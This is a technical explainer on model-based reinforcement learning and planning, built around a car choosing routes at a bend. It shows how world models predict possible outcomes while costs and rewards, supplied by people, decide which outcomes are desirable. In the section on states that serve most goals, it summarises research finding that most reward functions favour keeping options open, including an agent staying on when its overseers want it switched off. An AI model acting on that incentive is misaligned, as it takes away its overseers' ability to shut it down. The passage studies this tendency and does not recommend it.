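# Possible and Desirable Outcomes in Model-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning

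## What the model, the planner and the cost each do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated car, learns to act from a reward, a number that scores its behaviour. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, and uses the model's predictions to test plans before deciding what to do.

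Predicting a result doesn't show whether anyone would want it. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) wrote in an early version of *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, a paper on simulated driving, that learned dynamics (learned models of how a system changes from one moment to the next) estimate "only what is possible, not what is preferred". A later version contrasts possible with desirable behaviour and concludes that getting good behaviour from such a system depends entirely on whoever writes the reward function. They addressed the problem by training a model on expert driving. Other researchers have used costs that a user writes for the task at hand, estimates of what an agent can reliably bring about, human judgements, or limits on what may happen. All of these approaches assume that a model, a planner and a cost do separate jobs.

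### States, rewards and policies

The agent's situation is usually formalised as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, each describing the world at one moment, and a set of actions. Its transition model, $P(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A starting distribution gives the probability of each initial state. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks a reward for every step of delay, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$ in the standard infinite-horizon case. Engineers often use a cost instead, which is a reward with its sign reversed, so the planner minimises it.

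A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy over a planning horizon of $H$ steps produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it passes through. The discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory is its return. Chance can affect both the actions and the transitions, so designers compare policies by their expected return:

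$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The second form comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper on errors in learned models. Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The policy and the transition model together determine $F$, but they don't determine $R$, which someone must provide.

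The same paper defines an environment as an MDP without a reward function, and a task as an MDP without a transition model. For example, a street is an environment, and "get to the station quickly" and "keep the passengers comfortable" are two tasks that a driver might have in it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines a task by its reward function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the discount factor in the environment, whereas *General agents contain world models* (2025) removes both the reward and the discount and calls what remains a controlled Markov process. The second choice is cleaner for describing what a model does without anyone's preferences, because a discount can rank outcomes by itself.

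For example, a car has to round a bend to reach a goal, and a learned model predicts that any of three routes will get it there.

| Route | Path | Predicted time to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the car's own lane | 12 seconds |
| B | Across the grass verge | 8 seconds |
| C | In the opposite lane | 9 seconds |

The state is the car's position, heading and speed, and the action is one steering-and-speed command per second, so a horizon of 12 steps covers even the slowest route. If the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at every other moment, each route returns exactly 1 without a discount. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the returns are about 0.28 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.39 for C, so B, the grass verge, ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the reward does not yet account for grass or oncoming traffic.

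### One planning cycle

In model predictive control (MPC), the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action or the first few, and then plans again from the state it has reached. Prediction errors don't build up unnoticed, because each new plan starts from a new observation.

Inside each instalment the agent needs some way of finding a good plan among far too many candidates. A common choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search by repeated sampling that goes back to work by Rubinstein in the late 1990s. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) gives concrete settings for it, and with those settings one decision runs like this:

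1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a latent state, a compressed list of numbers. Most current systems predict in this form because predicting whole images is slow.
2. The planner samples 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The world model predicts where each sequence leads. It takes one action at a time and feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next.
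4. The cost function gives each predicted result a number.
5. The planner keeps the 10 sequences with the lowest cost and drops the other 290.
6. It refits the mean and variance of the Gaussian to those 10 and samples again from step 2, for 15 rounds in all.
7. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts over.

That comes to 4,500 imagined sequences for a single action. V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robot arms from Meta (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025), returns the mean of the final Gaussian instead of the best single sample. The manipulation robots in *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) carry out all 25 planned steps before taking a new observation.

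In the car example, the first round of samples scatters over the road and the verge. If the cost is travel time, the ten lowest-cost sequences will mostly cross the grass. The refitted Gaussian will move closer to them, and after a few rounds almost every new sample will be some version of route B. If the cost also adds ten seconds for leaving the lane, route A still has a cost of 12, while B has 18 and C has 19. The search would then settle on A, even with the same first 300 samples and the same predictions about them.

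Preference about the outcome therefore enters at step 4. The notation of Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, shows this clearly. Slightly simplified, the score of a plan $\mathbf{a}$ is

$$C(\hat z_H,\, z_g), \qquad \hat z_H = \text{the predicted latent state after } H \text{ steps of } \mathbf{a}$$

where $z_g$ is the encoded goal. The goal appears as an input to the cost $C$ and nowhere in the prediction $\hat z_H$. In V-JEPA 2-AC the cost is the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of a photograph of the goal. Swap the photograph and the same model serves another task. CEM has no second opinion to fall back on either: as Hara and Suzuki point out, it ranks candidates by the cost alone.

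Engineers also restrict what the planner may sample in step 2. For V-JEPA 2-AC, they capped each action at about 13 centimetres of hand movement, since larger movements are rare in its training data. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) draws candidates for its wheeled robots from a unicycle motion model, which lets a robot roll and turn but not slide sideways. These restrictions remove candidates before scoring, but they don't rank the candidates that remain. An engineer could use such a restriction to keep the car off the grass altogether.

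Two recent experiments come close to isolating the parts. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) changed only the cost and kept the encoder, the world model and the CEM settings fixed. Their main test, DotWall, simulates two rooms joined by a doorway, where a ball must reach a goal position. The original cost measured how much the predicted scene resembled the goal image, so a ball pressed against the wrong side of the wall could score well. They replaced it with a cost from a small network fitted to the order of events in earlier attempts. Success rose from 27 of 50 cases to 49 of 50, and from 6 of 25 to 24 of 25 when the ball and the goal were in different rooms. Since the world model was unchanged, it was already good enough for the extra cases. These are toy environments, and the gain in a second one,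 a maze, was smaller (82% to 96%).

Sommer and Schilling also varied the search. In the harder 100-step setting of a similar two-room world, they first replaced CEM's latent-distance cost with a learned estimate of the remaining steps to the goal. Success rose from 13.3% to 73.0% with one world model but fell from 52.0% to 49.3% with another, so a cost that helps with one model may not help with a different one. They then kept the learned cost and replaced CEM with a trained planner, which reached 99.3% and 94.0% success with the same two models. It imagined only 9 sequences per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. Planning needs both a cost that favours the right plans and a search that can find them.

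### Training with rewards and without them

A world model is a transition model learned from data. The data are records of what happened: a state, the action that followed, and the state after that. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty world models, gives maximum likelihood as the typical training method. The designer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded next states as probable as possible:

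$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log P_\theta(s'|s,a)$$

No term in this sum depends on whether $s'$ was a good place to end up.

V-JEPA 2-AC learned to predict the effects of a robot's actions without using any labels for reward, type of task, or whether the operator had succeeded. Its developers froze an encoder that they had already trained on ordinary video, then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. They cut the recordings into four-second clips of 16 frames and computed each action as the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip between one frame and the next. One term of the training loss is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the real next frame. A second term trains the model to predict two steps ahead from its own output, which is closer to how the planner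 will use it. The roughly 23,000 recordings included failures, which are still useful because a failed grasp shows what happens when the gripper closes in the wrong place.

*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) follows the same pattern, with a dataset that contains only observations and actions. A candidate plan gets its cost at test time, after training, when somebody uses the agent and may give it new tasks.

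The older pattern includes rewards in the training data. PlaNet, the system in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), learned a transition model, an observation model and a reward model from past episodes, then planned with CEM and MPC much as above. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) explains that this was fast because PlaNet could evaluate a plan by predicting only latent states and rewards, without predicting images. The formalism in *RLVR-World* (2025) treats the reward as one more dimension of the state, so predicting the state includes predicting the reward.

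A reward model learns to predict a number that a designer chose to record, so its predictions don't establish which outcomes are desirable. If the designer of the car's training data had rewarded speed alone, the model would learn to predict high rewards for driving over grass, and those predictions would be accurate.

Definitions of a world model differ on whether it includes the reward predictor. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often define a world model narrowly, as a transition function together with a reward predictor, while the wider AI literature uses the term for a general-purpose simulator. *Agentic World Modeling*, by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), places the planner, the policy, the reward and the discount outside the world model, as components that use its predictions. The second convention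 makes it easier to distinguish possible outcomes from desirable ones, because under the first, "the world model prefers B" can sound like a finding about the world.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that when the goal changes, a model's learned dynamics may still apply, but its reward predictor needs adapting. A model trained without rewards avoids this problem, but nothing in its training ensures that it keeps the details a later task needs. Hara and Suzuki measured one such loss in a block-stacking task. Success required the robot's hand to be within 2 centimetres of its goal position, but the hand position they read out of the model's latent state with a linear fit had a median error of 3.2 centimetres. The cost could therefore be similar for a plan that succeeded and one that failed. When they added a training term that encouraged the latent state to keep the positions of the hand and the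 block, success rose by about 5 percentage points from 30%. When the term covered only the hand, the readout error fell to 0.14 centimetres, but the success rate did not improve.

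## Possible outcomes: what a transition model says and leaves out

An outcome is possible if the transition model gives it a non-zero probability under some course of action. For the car at the bend, all three routes are possible, and so is a collision with an oncoming lorry. The argument that such a model doesn't determine which outcome is desirable has two premises, that training the model doesn't involve the reward and that reversing the reward reverses the ranking of policies without changing the transitions. But the first premise is false for some well-known systems, and researchers have found evidence about preferences where the argument seems to imply there is none.

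### Why the transitions give no ranking

Engineers usually fit rewards and transitions separately, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues explain in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They usually fit the transitions by maximum likelihood. Because that objective doesn't include the reward, changing the reward doesn't change which transition model fits best, even if the model is too simple to match the true transitions exactly.

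A reward can affect a transition model indirectly, through the training data. If the car was rewarded for speed while it gathered data, the data will contain a lot of fast driving and very little parking, and a small model will fit the fast driving better. The reward then affects where the model is accurate, but the model still doesn't encode fast driving as good.

The second premise follows from the formula for expected return, which weights each reward by the discounted visit count $F^{\pi}$. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a version with one reward per state, and write $V_R^{\pi}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under the reward $R$:

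$$V_R^{\pi} = \sum_s F^{\pi}(s)\,R(s), \qquad V_{-R}^{\pi} = -V_R^{\pi}$$

Replacing $R$ with $-R$ does not change the visit counts, but it changes the sign of every policy's value and so reverses the ranking of the policies.

A rule that ranks policies from the transitions alone must give the same ranking for $R$ and for $-R$, because the transitions are the same in both cases. But negating the reward reverses the order of any two policies with different returns, so the rule will rank them wrongly for at least one of those rewards.

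The three routes show how easily the order changes. Suppose the car spends all 12 seconds of route A in its own lane. On route B it spends 5 seconds in its own lane and 3 on the grass, and on route C it spends 5 seconds in its own lane and 4 in the opposite lane. The table gives each route's total reward, without a discount to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Reward per second | A | B | C | Best route |
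|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 everywhere | −12 | −8 | −9 | B |
| +1 everywhere | 12 | 8 | 9 | A |
| −1, with a further −4 on grass | −12 | −20 | −9 | C |
| −1, with a further −4 on grass or in the opposite lane | −12 | −20 | −25 | A |

The first reward suits a driver who cares only about time. The second, its negative, would suit a taxi driver whose meter charges by the second. The third makes sense on a closed road with a newly sown verge, and the fourth on an ordinary road. Each route takes the same number of seconds in every row.

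The reward function $-R$ is often an absurd thing to want, though a parent playing chess with a small child may be trying to lose. Calling it absurd is a judgement about rewards, which requires information that the transitions don't contain.

Turner and colleagues show that the transitions alone are enough to identify some courses of action that can't be the single best choice under any reward. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, moving back and forth between them earns a mixture of the two rewards, so staying in the better state earns at least as much. A planner can discard such plans before anyone has chosen a reward.

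### Possible outcomes and probable ones

The notation $P(s'|s,a)$ has the action on the right of the bar, and the argument depends on it. Many predictive models, including many video generators, receive only the present state and predict what comes next. If they fit their data well, they learn

$$P_{\text{data}}(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the behaviour of whoever produced the data. The formula mixes the physics of the car with the habits of its drivers.

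Suppose that 1,000 recordings of the bend show 990 drivers staying in their lane, 9 drifting into the opposite lane and 1 cutting across the grass. A model that receives only the state will give a probability of 0.1% to the car crossing the grass. A model that also receives the command "steer onto the verge" will give a probability close to 1. Both can be correct, because the first probability reflects how often drivers choose to steer that way, while the second reflects how the car responds when they do. If the recordings had been of rally drivers, the first probability would be much higher and the second would barely change.

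A model without actions can therefore look as if it has preferences. It rarely predicts that the car will leave the road, because most drivers don't want that to happen. Some planners use this deliberately by training the model on data from expert drivers. With ordinary data, the model learns whatever is common. If most drivers on a road break the speed limit, it will predict speeding, and if few of them stop to help after an accident, it will predict driving past.

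Suppose a video model is trained on ordinary dashboard footage in which one clip in 100,000 contains a crash. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about one in 100,000 of its samples will contain a crash. An engineer who draws 300 samples to check whether a manoeuvre is safe has roughly a 0.3% chance of seeing one. Seeing none would not show that a crash is impossible or that the model has learned to avoid crashes. Crashes are rare in the footage because the drivers avoided them, and those drivers may not have been attempting the manoeuvre the engineer is checking.

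Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, call the same difficulty the "curse of rarity". As traffic scenes become more complex, dangerous events make up a rapidly shrinking share of the data. Their main example is a left turn across oncoming traffic. The crossing will most likely be clear, but a pedestrian might step out from behind an obstruction, and that less likely outcome may determine whether the car can justify accelerating. The paper is conceptual, so the expectation that driving video models will seldom predict crashes is based on the make-up of their training data, not on a measured crash rate.

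Adding the action as an input removes most, but not always all, of the influence of the drivers' habits. Drivers who know that a bridge is icy slow down, but they still skid more often than drivers on dry roads. If the camera can't show ice, a model trained on their recordings may learn to predict that slowing down makes a skid more likely, because the recordings show slow speeds followed by skids. Including the ice in the state would remove this false pattern. More generally, Ma and colleagues point out that recorded data show only the results of actions that people took, so claims about other actions need further assumptions about cause and effect. Where nobody has tried an action, the model has to extrapolate, and its prediction may be false.

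### Evidence of preferences in the state of the world

A visitor can learn something about people from the room they live in. If a vase has stood in the middle of the floor for years without breaking, they have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this observation into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which infers a reward function from a single state.

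RLSP assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the environment for $T$ steps before the robot arrives and observes the state $s_0$. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. For any candidate $\theta$, the algorithm adds up the probability of every past that could have led to $s_0$:

$$p(s_0|\theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0\,|\,\theta)$$

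RLSP then searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable. It predicts how Alice would have behaved under each set of weights by assuming she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better than the rest. If Alice hadn't cared about vases, many of her likely paths would have gone through the vase, so an intact vase is evidence that she did care.

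The researchers tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions usually left something out. They compared it with a robot that followed the instructions literally and with two penalties for side effects, one for any change to the features of the initial state and the other for making states harder to reach.

| Test | Literal instructions | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost states | RLSP |
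|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples without any instruction to do so | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, uninstructed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase that was never near Alice's path | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

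In the apple test, the robot's specified reward was zero, but it saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and began to pick more. The penalties couldn't produce this behaviour, because they only discourage change. In the battery test, RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because one was missing. Wanting the train to run and disliking batteries explain the scene almost equally well.

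The last test failed because Alice would never have walked near the vase even if she didn't care about it, so the unbroken vase was not evidence that she did. When the robot no longer had Alice's starting position, it considered paths that went past the vase and learned to avoid the vase.

RLSP infers preferences from more than the transition model. The researchers supplied the correct transitions, wrote the features by hand and, most importantly, assumed that Alice tends to get what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that preferences can't be inferred from behavior without an assumption of that kind.

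They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ turns the reward $R$ into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. Now define a reversed planner $-p$, which does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

and the two descriptions produce identical behaviour. A driver who takes route A may want to stay in the lane and be good at it. On the other description, the driver wants to leave the lane and is perfectly bad at it. Watching the driver for longer doesn't help, because the two descriptions match in every situation.

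A preference for simpler descriptions doesn't rule out the second one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Adding two minus signs to a program takes very little code, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. Other descriptions, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy, are likely to be simpler than any sensible one, because a sensible description has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision, which takes a lot of information. Their argument that sensible descriptions are more complex is qualitative, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right description is the shortest.

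Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. They call these "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, contrasts it with a pair of physical theories that make identical predictions. It makes no practical difference which of the theories a person uses, but the choice between preferences matters a great deal, because a robot that helps Alice to get $R$ will do the opposite of one that helps her to get $-R$.

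Most people would readily assume that Alice isn't perfectly perverse, so the reversed planner is mainly a problem of principle. Ordinary biases cause more trouble in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when a person repeatedly makes the same mistake, an algorithm that treats mistakes as random noise infers a preference instead. Shah and colleagues mention a different gap, which is that RLSP wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there.

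### Models trained on reward and value

MuZero is a counterexample to the first premise. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a system that learns its own model of a game without being given the rules. One network encodes the board or screen as a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a move, and produces a reward and the next hidden state. A third uses the hidden state to predict the value of the position and the moves worth considering. MuZero uses the three networks to search a tree of possible moves, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

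During training, MuZero runs its model for five imagined steps alongside a recorded game and minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k_t) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k_t)\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares predicted rewards with real ones, the second compares predicted values with the returns that followed, and the third compares predicted moves with those the search preferred. The final term keeps the parameters small. No term compares the hidden state with the next board position, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition part of the model has no explicit target of its own. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times the human reference score.

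Grimm and colleagues explain why this kind of training can succeed. Planning often proceeds by repeated updates to a value function $v$, which estimates the future reward from each state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates. A value-equivalent model can be wrong about everything else. If the car's reward depends only on time, the model can represent grass as tarmac as long as it predicts the times correctly. This can help a small model, which has little room for irrelevant detail. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training sometimes misses an available value-equivalent model because it uses the limited capacity on details that don't affect the plan.

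For these models the best fit does depend on the reward, so the first premise applies only to models trained to predict transitions. The conclusion still holds, because MuZero's reward came from outside the model. In the board games it was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the researchers had reversed those signs, the same networks, trained with the same search, would have learned to lose. Preferences about outcomes are normally introduced when the planner applies a cost function, but in MuZero they are already part of the training target.

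Moving it there makes the model harder to reuse. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's learned models could predict the rewards that various policies would earn, using 30 agents trained on each of two simple control problems and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models were generally too inaccurate, and their errors grew as the policies differed more from those that had collected the training data. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours moves that its policy network rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those. A user with a different goal would need predictions about other moves, for which the model is less accurate.

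One remedy is to make the model predict observations as well. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) did this with MuZero. The model matched the environment more closely, but the role of planning stayed essentially the same.

Another is to require the model to give correct updates for more policies and value functions. Grimm and colleagues show that each addition leaves fewer acceptable models. In a world with four states, three actions and known rewards, the possible transition functions have 36 free dimensions. Requiring correct updates for three suitably different policies and two value functions leaves at most 24, and with four independent value functions only the true transitions remain. A model that must give correct updates for every possible goal is therefore an ordinary transition model again, and the reward has no influence on it. *Proper Value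 Equivalence* (2021) pursued a version closer to MuZero's training, in which the model only has to reproduce the actual value functions of the chosen policies.

### States that serve most goals

The transitions show which states keep options open, and an agent with more options can usually do better, whatever its goal. A car that has stopped before the bend can still take any of the three routes, while a car stuck in the mud beside the road can't take any. The transitions therefore seem to give some information about which of these states is preferable.

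Turner and colleagues gave this idea a precise form. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy for the reward $R$, and the formula averages over many possible rewards. It subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent does not control where it starts, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single-step reward.

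In one of their examples, each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. Another state lets the agent stay where it is or move to a neighbour and stay there. Its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. A third state, with a neighbour that the agent can visit but not stay in, has a power of about 0.59 when the discount factor is 0.9.

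These averages depend on how likely each reward is, so Turner and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't require choosing probabilities. If you take any reward function and reassign its values to different states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open, provided the environment has certain symmetries. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considered a similar toy example in which the agent maximises its average reward per step, and showed that at least three-quarters favour avoiding the terminal state. The paper suggests that the share could be far higher in larger environments, and that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

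So the transitions do contain information about usefulness. Usefulness differs from desirability because a useful state helps with opposite goals. Stopping before the bend helps a driver who wants to stay in the lane as much as one who wants to plough up the verge, so its usefulness can't determine which of them should get their way. Counting reward functions can't determine this either, because the reward a particular person cares about may be in the minority. Turner and colleagues say the necessary symmetries occur in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. The people in charge of a robot may well want it to switch off when they ask, even if most of the rewards it could have had would make staying on the better choice.

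### Whether risk belongs inside the model

Some researchers in 2026 want considerations of safety to shape the model itself. Ma and colleagues argue that engineers can't leave risk until after the prediction. If the model's compressed state has lost the parked van that might hide a pedestrian, a cost function that runs later has no way of recovering it. They propose a "risk-informed world model" and sketch a training loss for it:

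$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \lambda_v\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda_r\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} + \lambda_m\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The others are errors in estimating value, risk and the agent's room for recovery, and the weights $\lambda$ control how much each one affects what the model keeps. For example, two predicted scenes may look almost the same, but in one a guardrail and a neighbouring car leave no space to swerve. A pixel-based error measure would hardly reflect this difference, although the lack of space could determine whether the car should go ahead.

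Chu and colleagues keep the traditional division, with the reward and the planner outside the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats prediction and evaluation as separate stages, because investigators need to know after an accident whether the system predicted the wrong future or predicted the right one and made an unsafe choice. Those failures need different repairs, and they are harder to tell apart when one network both predicts and evaluates.

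The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ma and colleagues want a separate safety filter to accept, change or reject each action, so the world model doesn't have to enforce anything. Wang and colleagues include a safety cost among the things a world model may predict. They also share the concern about lost information, and distinguish a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. They warn that models such as MuZero may drop that detail, because what those models preserve depends largely on rewards and tasks. Chu and colleagues judge a world model by the quality of the decisions it supports, which gives them a reason to care about what it leaves out.

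Ma and colleagues make the stronger argument about representation. Every compressed state leaves something out, and the designer of a driving model ought to make sure that it keeps the parked van. Somebody else still has to rank the outcomes. A recording can show whether the model was right to predict that the car would have half a metre to spare, but it can't confirm the judgement that half a metre is too little.

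Mixing the two also has a drawback, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge. If engineers show the model extra examples of rare events, they have to correct its probabilities afterwards. In the dashboard example, repeating every crash clip 1,000 times would teach the model that about one clip in 100 ends in a crash, when the true rate is one in 100,000. A planner that relied on the uncorrected rate might never pull out of a junction. Ma and colleagues also leave open how to combine physical harm with comfort, traffic rules and finishing the journey, and how large a difference in any of these should change the car's action.

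## Costs that a user supplies at test time

When a model is trained without rewards, the user supplies the cost at test time. It can be a program, a goal state, a photograph, a map of hazards or an instruction in words. Whatever the form, the user leaves out some preferences, and the planner treats outcomes that differ only in those respects as equally good.

### Five forms of cost

Suppose the world model predicts that a plan will lead through the states $\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_H$, and let $\hat z_H$ be the latent form of $\hat s_H$.

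| Form | Cost of the plan | What the user leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coded reward | $-\sum_t R(\hat s_t, a_t)$ | Anything the code doesn't measure |
| Goal state or region | 0 if $\hat s_H$ is in the region $G$, otherwise 1 | The route |
| Goal image | $d(\hat z_H, z_g)$ | The route, and which details of the picture matter |
| Hazard map | $\sum_t m(\hat s_t)$ | The destination, and any hazard missing from the map |
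| Instruction | $-\sum_t R_\ell(\hat s_t, a_t)$ | Whatever the speaker took for granted |

In these formulas, $d$ is a distance between latent states, $z_g$ is the encoded goal image, and $m$ is the map's value at a place. $R_\ell$ is a reward function that a language model writes from the instruction $\ell$.

A coded reward suits environments whose state is a list of named quantities. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used coded rewards to test OneLife, a system that learns the rules of a survival game as short programs. OneLife learned from a single episode, without rewards or goals. The researchers then wrote a reward function and two plans for each of three scenarios. In one scenario, an agent in poor health had to defeat two zombies, either by attacking at once or by first gathering wood and making a sword. The sword plan did more damage per second in both the learned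 model and the real game. In the other two scenarios, the better plan was also the same in the model and the game. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would pick the better plan in all three scenarios one time in eight. However, the learned model ranked the true next state first among 7 to 11 candidates only 18.7% of the time, so a coded reward can sometimes separate a good plan from a poor one without very accurate predictions.

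The user has less to specify with a goal region, but a cost of 0 or 1 makes the search difficult. If none of the 300 sampled plans reaches the region, they all have a cost of 1, and the planner has no basis for choosing which ten to keep. Engineers can use the distance to the goal as the cost instead, but this assumes that closer is better. That assumption can fail on a bend, where the plan that reduces the straight-line distance fastest may cut across the grass.

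A hazard map assigns a cost to each location, and the planner adds up the costs along a path. Rhinehart and colleagues used one to steer a simulated car around potholes. A hazard missing from the map adds no cost, so the planner will route the car through it as readily as along an open road. The planner also needs a goal, because otherwise the lowest-cost plan may be to stay parked.

Instructions are the most natural way for most people to specify a cost. Khan and colleagues point to several systems in which a language model turns an instruction into reward code. Many planners that work from camera images can't yet use instructions. *V-JEPA 2* leaves language goals to future work, and *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes actions in language, such as "move slightly left", but still gives the goal as an image. Instructions also rely on shared assumptions. A taxi driver told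 to "get round this bend as fast as you can" will stay on the road, but code that only counts seconds doesn't penalize leaving it. A language model may add the missing terms, but someone then needs to check whether the user would have chosen them.

### What an omitted term allows

The three routes around the bend show what happens as a user fills in a cost one term at a time:

| Cost | A: own lane | B: verge | C: opposite lane | Chosen route |
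|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 | 8 | 9 | B |
| Time, plus 10 for the verge | 12 | 18 | 9 | C |
| Time, plus 10 for the verge and 10 for the opposite lane | 12 | 18 | 19 | A |

After seeing route B, the user adds a penalty for grass, and the planner switches to route C, which is more dangerous and had ranked second from the start. Leaving out a cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the planner may choose a route through anything the user didn't penalize. These omissions matter more often than they would by chance, because shortcuts often save time by crossing something that people usually avoid.

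The size of each penalty matters too. At this bend, any penalty above 4 for the verge and above 3 for the opposite lane will select A. On a longer bend where A took 20 seconds and the other routes took the same time as before, a penalty of 10 would select B again, because B's total of 18 would be less than A's 20. A penalty of 1,000 would prevent this, but the car would then take a 15-minute detour rather than drive briefly on the grass, even if a fallen tree blocked its lane. The user has to set the penalty for situations they haven't seen. Unlike a penalty, a limit, including one given as an image of what to avoid, can't be outweighed by any saving in time.

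### Planning towards a photograph

A photograph saves the user from listing terms and setting prices. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm model from Meta, encodes the goal photograph $x_g$ as $z_g = E(x_g)$ and scores a plan by

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \big\lVert \hat z_T - z_g \big\rVert_1$$

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted latent state and the goal's. Its developers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded actions. Octo had learned from more than a million recordings before the researchers trained it further on the same robot dataset. The table gives average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

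| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

In the reaching tests, the hand came within 4 centimetres of its goal. In one test for which the researchers plotted the cost of different movements, the lowest-cost movement went in the right direction but only about half as far as the correct one. This kind of error does little harm when the robot plans again after every step.

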